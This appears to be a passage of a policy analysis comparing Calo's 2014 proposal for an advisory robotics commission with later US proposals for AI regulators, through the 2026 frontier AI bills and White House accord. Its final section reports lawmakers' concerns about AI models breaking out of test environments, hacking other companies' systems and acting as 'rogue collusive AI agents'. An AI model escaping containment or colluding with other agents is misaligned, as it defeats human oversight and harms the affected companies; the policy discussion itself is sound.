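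The agencies already in charge had a problem with capture too. Reason cited an interview with Jim Williams, the head of the FAA's drone office, who said that licensed pilots complained to him about losing business to unapproved drone operators. "We will investigate those," he said. An outside adviser with no duties towards pilots could have told the FAA which complaints concerned safety. Capture is therefore a good argument for separating the commission's advice from its promotion of the industry, but a weaker one for leaving drones entirely to the FAA.

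### Radio, railways, steam and the internet

Calo thought it would be "odd and anomalous" to suppose that the country had finished creating agencies for particular technologies, and he cited the radio and railway agencies as precedents. Thierer answered that Calo had not asked whether they did any good. Those agencies are also poor models for an advisory agency.

Calo dated the Federal Radio Commission to 1926, but Congress created it in the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which became law that February. From the start it could license stations, assign their frequencies, set their power and make regulations. It needed these powers because stations on the same frequency drown each other out. The commission had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, according to *February 1927*, an account by the government's Institute for Telecommunication Sciences. Advice would not have persuaded many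 stations to change frequency. Robots in 2014 presented no comparable shortage.

The radio commission's later history supports Thierer, although he did not use it. Congress intended most of the commission's powers to pass to the Secretary of Commerce after one year, but it extended them for another year in 1928, made them indefinite in 1929, and replaced the commission with the more powerful FCC in 1934. The law also contained safeguards of the kind Thierer asked for. No commissioner could have a financial interest in broadcasting or in making radios, and no more than three of the five could belong to one party. Many people nevertheless thought the large companies had received the best frequencies.

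Calo's railway example was the Federal Railroad Administration. Reason pointed out that this agency dates only from the 1966 law that created the Department of Transportation, whereas the Interstate Commerce Commission had begun regulating railways in 1887. In Reason's account, the railway companies promptly captured the commission and used it against their customers. Historians still argue over whether the companies or their customers gained more, but Reason is right about the order of events. A better example for Calo would have been the railway commission that Massachusetts set up in 1869, which could do little except investigate and publish its findings but had considerable influence for years by doing so.

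Calo had warned that other countries could overtake the United States in innovation for the first time since steam power. Thierer replied by asking whether America had needed a "Federal Steam Agency" to lead in that field. It did acquire something like one. After a series of steamboat explosions, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in the 1830s to find out why boilers burst. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and set up a proper system of federal inspectors in 1852. The industry had grown without them, as Thierer would expect, but many passengers died in the meantime. The government had also sought expert advice before it regulated, which was the order Calo preferred.

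Thierer's stronger precedent is the internet, which grew without a federal computing or internet commission to guide it. In a 1997 framework, the Clinton administration told governments to let the private sector lead, and American companies came to dominate the field. Calo agreed that early restraint had helped the internet, but thought the government could not be so relaxed about machines that can injure people.

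The internet is good evidence against early licensing, but weaker evidence against an adviser that funds research. It grew out of ARPANET, a Defense Department network, so it relied on public money and government engineers from the beginning. Reason cited the ban on commercial e-mail by ARPANET's administrators to show how badly officials foresee the future. That is a fair warning about rules, but Congress had an adviser on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, for most of the years in which ARPANET developed into the internet, and nobody blames that office for holding it back.

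### Courts instead of an agency

Thierer thought existing law could handle most of the harm robots might do. Someone injured by a robot can sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products. His Technology Liberation Front post quoted John Villasenor, who had concluded in another Brookings paper that courts had "generally gotten things right" when new technologies raised questions of product liability. Where the country needed new rules, Thierer wanted Congress to write them instead of delegating the hard choices to unelected officials.

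Calo worried about emergent behavior. Suppose a household robot teaches itself, after its sale, to clean faster by stacking the chairs, and a stack falls on a child. To prove negligence, the family must show that the maker failed to guard against a harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and many states apply a similar test to claims about defective design. The maker will reply that nobody programmed the stacking or could have predicted it. But a judge can put the question more broadly, because a company that sells a robot that learns by moving heavy objects can foresee that it will sometimes drop one. The outcome therefore depends on how broadly the judge describes the harm. This makes such cases hard to predict, but that is a lesser problem than Calo's "victims without perpetrators".

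A more difficult example of his is @RealHumanPraise, a Twitter bot created by the comedian Stephen Colbert that combined phrases from film reviews with the names of Fox News personalities. One message suggested that a presenter had got drunk on communion wine. A public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The bot had no knowledge of whether its message was true, and Colbert might never have seen it. Product liability would not help the presenter much, because it deals mainly with physical injury and damage to property.

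The Toyota litigation supports Thierer up to a point, since the plaintiffs' expert challenged information that NASA had accepted. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and Toyota then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the technical questions. Calo also did not want to replace lawsuits, and his commission would have helped judges by filing briefs. He worried about too much liability, and had argued that companies selling robots for customers to program as they like should be immune from suits over what those customers do. Thierer's case for the courts is a serious objection to pre-market approval, under which a company may sell a product only after a regulator has reviewed it, but a weak one to an advisory commission.

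### Robots and computers

Five months before the Brookings paper, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow responded to an earlier article by Calo by questioning whether robots are a distinct category. In *Why it is not possible to regulate robots* (The Guardian, 2014), he described a robot as a computer that causes physical change in the world. By that standard, his kitchen blender was a robot because it had a heating element and a programmable timer. He wrote that code can kill in a traffic signal as well as in a driverless car. He could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots but be of no use for computers.

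Doctorow thought that robots could be regulated, despite his column's title. He objected to rules about which instructions a computer may run, because engineers only know how to build computers that can run any program. He was happy for governments to require public reviews of code, or a driving test for driverless cars, and for courts to penalise bad programming. Calo's commission could have helped to design that driving test.

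Calo replied that embodiment changes how the law treats a fault, and he relied mainly on the economic loss doctrine. If the software in a warehouse freezes and the owner loses a day's sales, the doctrine leaves the owner only a claim under the contract, and software contracts tend to disclaim responsibility. But if the same fault sends a forklift over a worker's foot, the worker can sue. Calo also pointed to a federal statute that stops courts from treating Facebook as the publisher of what its users post. He doubted that it would protect an app store if one of its drone apps injured somebody.

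These examples show that software makers face new legal risks once their products can hurt people. They do not quite answer Doctorow, because the doctrine depends on the kind of harm rather than the kind of machine. The maker of a faulty traffic signal could not rely on the doctrine after a fatal crash either. Calo could call the signal a robot because it acts on the world fairly directly, but then the blender would also be a robot, and the category would cover most modern appliances.

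Calo also had a more persuasive fallback argument. Even if robots are just computers, he wrote, computers have become more powerful and increasingly act on the world without human intervention, and few civilian officials understand them, so the government would still need a body that does. This argument still supports a commission but no longer limits it to robots, and Thierer had already objected that the commission would become a "Federal Computing Commission". Thierer argued that robots run on the same processors, networks and sensors as other computing technology, and that a cyberattack could do as much damage as a robot.

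A vague boundary is a serious defect in an enforcement agency, because companies need to know whether they must obey the agency. It matters less for an adviser, since nobody has to follow its advice and it can decline questions it is not equipped to answer. Thierer's objection therefore depends largely on his prediction of mission creep. A vague boundary would still be a practical problem for an advisory commission, because a handful of engineers could not keep up with all of computing.

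Embodiment has become a less useful dividing line since 2014, because much of the debate now concerns chatbots and other software without a body. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2025, Representative Hank Johnson described a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. A federal judge had allowed her product liability claims to proceed in May 2025. The case fits Doctorow's view that the same principles can apply to robots and computers. It also somewhat supports Thierer's confidence in the courts, although they could act only after the boy's death.

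Calo's other two properties have held up better. People respond to chatbots as if they were people, often more strongly than they respond to warehouse robots, and developers regularly find abilities in their models that they did not predict. Calo included artificial intelligence in the commission's remit from the start, so its staff could have worked on chatbots without a new law. But by then the commission would have been well on the way to becoming the computing commission that Thierer predicted.

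### Thierer's position in 2025

By 2025 Thierer was at the R Street Institute, another free-market research group, and his main target was state legislation. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May, he said computing and the internet had been "born free" and that AI should be too. He argued that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law already covered most of the harm AI might do, and he supported a moratorium on state AI rules. The House included one in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July.

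In written testimony that September, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to override state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He proposed that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety and security of those models, and said Congress could give them "additional authority and funding" to do this. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Representative Laurel Lee asked him whether Congress should designate a single federal entity to develop standards. He began with "Yes, absolutely", which may have been only politeness, then praised the center as "a new technical body" that both President Biden and President Trump had supported.

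Thierer still opposed licensing and did not ask for a new agency. In the same testimony he warned that America would not have led in digital technology if a "California Computer Commission" had licensed every aspect of computing. But he preferred federal oversight partly because state officials lack the necessary technical expertise, which is close to Calo's complaint about Nevada. He also proposed giving more authority to an advisory agency less than two years old, although he had warned in 2014 that such bodies tend to gain power. His main safeguard was continuing oversight by Congress, which Calo's commission would also have had.

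## Later proposals for a US AI regulator

Several people designed federal bodies for AI after Calo published his paper, and most of them wanted powers that he had deliberately left out. To see how far the designs differ, suppose a small company builds a wheeled robot that carries groceries along the pavements of San Francisco. To steer the robot, the company pays a large AI developer to use its general-purpose model and connects the model to the robot's cameras and motors. Millions of other customers use the same model to answer questions and write code.

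Under Calo's design, a city could consult the commission before deciding whether to permit a robot. The commission's engineers might recommend a trial on wide pavements at quiet hours, but the city could ignore them. If nobody consulted the commission, it might never examine the robot.

### Certificates, approvals and licences

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Oregon, proposed a certification agency in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). It would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Certification would instead limit companies' liability in court. If a certified robot knocked over a pedestrian, she would have to prove that somebody had been negligent. If the robot was uncertified, the companies behind it would owe her damages however careful they had been, and she could collect the full amount from any one of them. She would probably choose the AI developer,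 as the richest, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep its model out of uncertified robots.

This addresses Calo's "victims without perpetrators" more directly than an adviser could, because the pedestrian would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen what the uncertified robot did. If the robot were certified, the pedestrian would still have to show this, since negligence depends on foreseeability. The agency would also have to know what it was certifying, because a model that behaves well as a chatbot may not behave well when it controls a motor.

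Andrew Tutt argued for pre-market approval in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Developers of the most complex and dangerous algorithms would first have to show that their products were safe and effective for their intended use, and that there were adequate safeguards against misuse. Other algorithms would face only standards or disclosure rules. He sketched a scale of complexity from programs that follow fixed instructions to ones that could repeatedly improve themselves.

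Tutt's agency could keep the grocery robot off the pavement until the agency approved it. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. If the agency approved the model once, it would learn little about how the model steers around a pushchair, but if it reviewed every product containing the model, it would face thousands of applications.

Calo cited Tutt in his 2017 essay *Artificial Intelligence Policy* as an example of calls for a body to vet dangerous systems, but did not endorse the idea. He also found some merit in the piecemeal approach he had called hopeless in 2014, because it lets agencies experiment and adapt to different settings. The citation does not prove that either man influenced the other.

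The proposal closest to Calo's came from Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group in Washington. In 2018 it published a paper by its general counsel, Ryan Clough, who wanted a new federal authority to lend expertise to the rest of the government. Like Calo, Clough hoped to strengthen the agencies that oversee particular sectors and draw technical people into public service. He also wanted the authority to identify gaps in the law, coordinate international policy, and protect public values when the government buys AI. None of these five goals involves approving products or punishing companies.

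Clough's reasons differed from Calo's. Calo worried mostly about officials who misunderstood machines, while Clough argued that AI was more likely to misjudge and mistreat people with little power, who also had less chance of a remedy. The group's announcement of the paper does not mention Calo, and the resemblance between the proposals is not enough to show that Clough borrowed from him.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went much further at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences and enforce safety standards. The agency would deal with the model's developer, probably long before the grocery company became a customer, and would have no particular reason to examine the robot. Withdrawing the licence could stop the robot, but might also stop everything else that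 ran on the model. Altman's threshold does not depend on embodiment, which was the first of Calo's three reasons for treating robots as a separate subject.

### Objections to licensing

Many critics suspected that licences would protect the companies asking for them. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argued this from experience in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million radio licences. Broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse voices and fair coverage in return for their licences, but the industry got those duties weakened or removed. Wheeler concluded that licensing had made companies rich and powerful without giving the public much control over them.

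He also thought people would evade the system. The FCC had once closed a pirate radio station that consisted of only a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. "Pirate AI" would be possible too, because anyone can download an open model and modify it.

The comparison with radio is only partly convincing. The FCC has to turn applicants away because frequencies are scarce, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests, as states do with drivers. Established companies would still gain if the tests were expensive. Altman's threshold would exempt small developers only until they came close enough to the frontier to compete with OpenAI. A regulator could not recall an open model that thousands of people had already copied, but unlicensed training of a new frontier model would be hard to hide because it takes a large data centre.

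Wheeler liked the rest of Altman's proposal. He wanted a dedicated federal agency with technical expertise and the power to enforce standards on everyone who offers AI, not just a few licence holders. Industry, government and civil society would draft the standards together. The standards would cover a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. His favourite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on interference because it gave off a weak radio signal. A similar standard might set how reliably the grocery robot must stop for a child. The agency could then penalise the grocery company for failing to meet that standard, which Altman's agency could not easily do.

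This is an enforcement agency, so it goes well beyond Calo's commission, but it would suit the grocery robot better than licensing the underlying model would. It is less suitable for harms so large that a later penalty would be of little use.

OpenAI moved away from licensing. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A blueprint that OpenAI hosted in 2026 called for compulsory evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that even this requirement would depend on whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

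### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

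Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer. They include risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In November, Trahan released a revision that makes the federal rules a minimum instead. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

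Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is what Altman meant by licensing in 2023. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also include civil penalties for violations and emergency powers against models that pose a serious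 and immediate danger.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues interpreted as allowing it to ban research done entirely by AI. If Congress passed the draft, an advisory agency would gain binding powers, much as Thierer had expected of Calo's commission, though it would get them publicly from Congress rather than by stretching its own remit.

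The bills also differ on who should do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, while SAFE relies on government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about the OpenAI blueprint, noted that there were only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That favours SAFE, if the government can recruit the testers. But most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, although its emergency powers would apply almost at once.

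Under any of the three proposals, the regulator would deal with the grocery robot's model before the grocery company did. FRONTIER and MONITOR would have outside organisations assess the model, and MONITOR would also require the developer to wait for approval. SAFE would have government evaluators test it inside the developer's offices. If they found it could carry out dangerous cyberattacks, the Commerce Secretary could block it, and the robot would need other software. If the robot only ran over people's feet, the regulator would have little reason to step in. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim might be able to sue the developer as well as the grocery company. San Francisco would still have to decide about the permit without any more help than it has now.

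| Proposal | What it covers | Powers | Where it sits | Existing agencies and states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo, 2014 | Robots and AI | Advice, research funding, court briefs | New agency | Keep their powers |
| Scherer, 2016 | AI systems in commercial use | Certifies systems; cannot ban them | New agency | Courts still decide injury claims |
| Tutt, 2017 | Algorithms, according to complexity and danger | Sets standards; approves the most dangerous before sale | New agency like the FDA | A central regulator leads on algorithms |
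| Clough, 2018 | AI, including the government's own | Expert help and coordination | New federal authority | Sector agencies receive more support |
| Altman, 2023 | Models above a capability threshold | Grants and withdraws licences; enforces safety standards | New agency | Left open |
| Wheeler, 2024 | All providers of AI | Approves and enforces standards; no licences | New agency | Laws on fraud and discrimination still apply |
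| FRONTIER Act, revised 2026 | Frontier models | Evaluations; can block models; no binding safety standards | Commerce Department | Stronger state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Advanced models | Approval before release | Commerce Department | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 draft | Frontier models | Tests inside companies, binding standards, blocking, limits on pace | Commerce Department | Center for AI Standards and Innovation gains powers; stronger state laws stand |

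States may act before Congress does. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to a later California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026 a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and to limit AI's role in building its own successors. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations from January.

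### The White House accord and the charge of capture

The federal government already has a voluntary arrangement with the largest companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is implementing the accord. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports his appointment. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

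An auditor could start work on the grocery robot's model much sooner than a regulator that Congress has yet to create. But the company would pay the auditor and might not rehire one that found too many problems. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. The auditors will have no more reason than the Commerce regulator to examine the robot itself.

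Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed compulsory rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

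There was no agency for Anthropic to capture yet, so Sacks's charge makes more sense as a prediction that the company would help write rules that suited it better than its rivals. Others shared his suspicion. In November, people who disagree about almost everything else in AI, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

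There is some evidence for that accusation. In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. The draft is good evidence that the company pursued its own interests, but it suggests that Anthropic wanted light rules, not heavy ones that would shut out competitors. Amodei's November plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and the waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. The plan could still favour large companies if compliance were expensive and the rules covered smaller companies. Whether it would depends on thresholds and costs, which are easier to settle in a bill than in an argument about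 Amodei's motives.

### From officials' mistakes to catastrophic risk

Calo proposed the commission to prevent avoidable mistakes, such as a badly worded driverless-car law. In 2017 he wrote that AI posed no existential threat "in anything like the foreseeable future", and he worried that talk of an apocalypse would distract officials from the harm AI was already doing. But he accepted that even a remote existential risk deserved some thought.

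Calo relied partly on AI researchers who saw no path to a machine that could match people across all subjects. He wrote that nothing in the field pointed towards reproducing even the full intelligence of a lower mammal. That was a reasonable reading of the research in 2017, when the best systems were very good at one game or one kind of image. General-purpose models have since undermined that reading. By November 2026 the debate in Washington was about how soon AI could train a more powerful successor by itself. Hashim and colleagues cited evidence that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's development work. Whether such systems would escape human control is a separate question, but Calo's reason for putting it off no longer holds.

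CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government, worried about overregulation, had actively opposed state laws on frontier AI. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months but began to take them seriously in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity.

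The bills' sponsors now speak openly of catastrophe. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", and Trahan's revision added a category for the dangers of AI that improves itself. Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had heard about an existential threat to humankind for years, and that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

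This motive explains why all three bills include a power that Calo did not want. Advice is often enough when a mistake can be reversed, as when Nevada passed a bad definition of a driverless car and later repealed it. But an official who thinks a model could cause a disaster within days of its release needs to be able to stop it. The official also has to recognise which model is dangerous, and a Commerce Department without enough good engineers would have to rely on the developer's account or borrow experts, as NHTSA borrowed NASA's to examine Toyotas.
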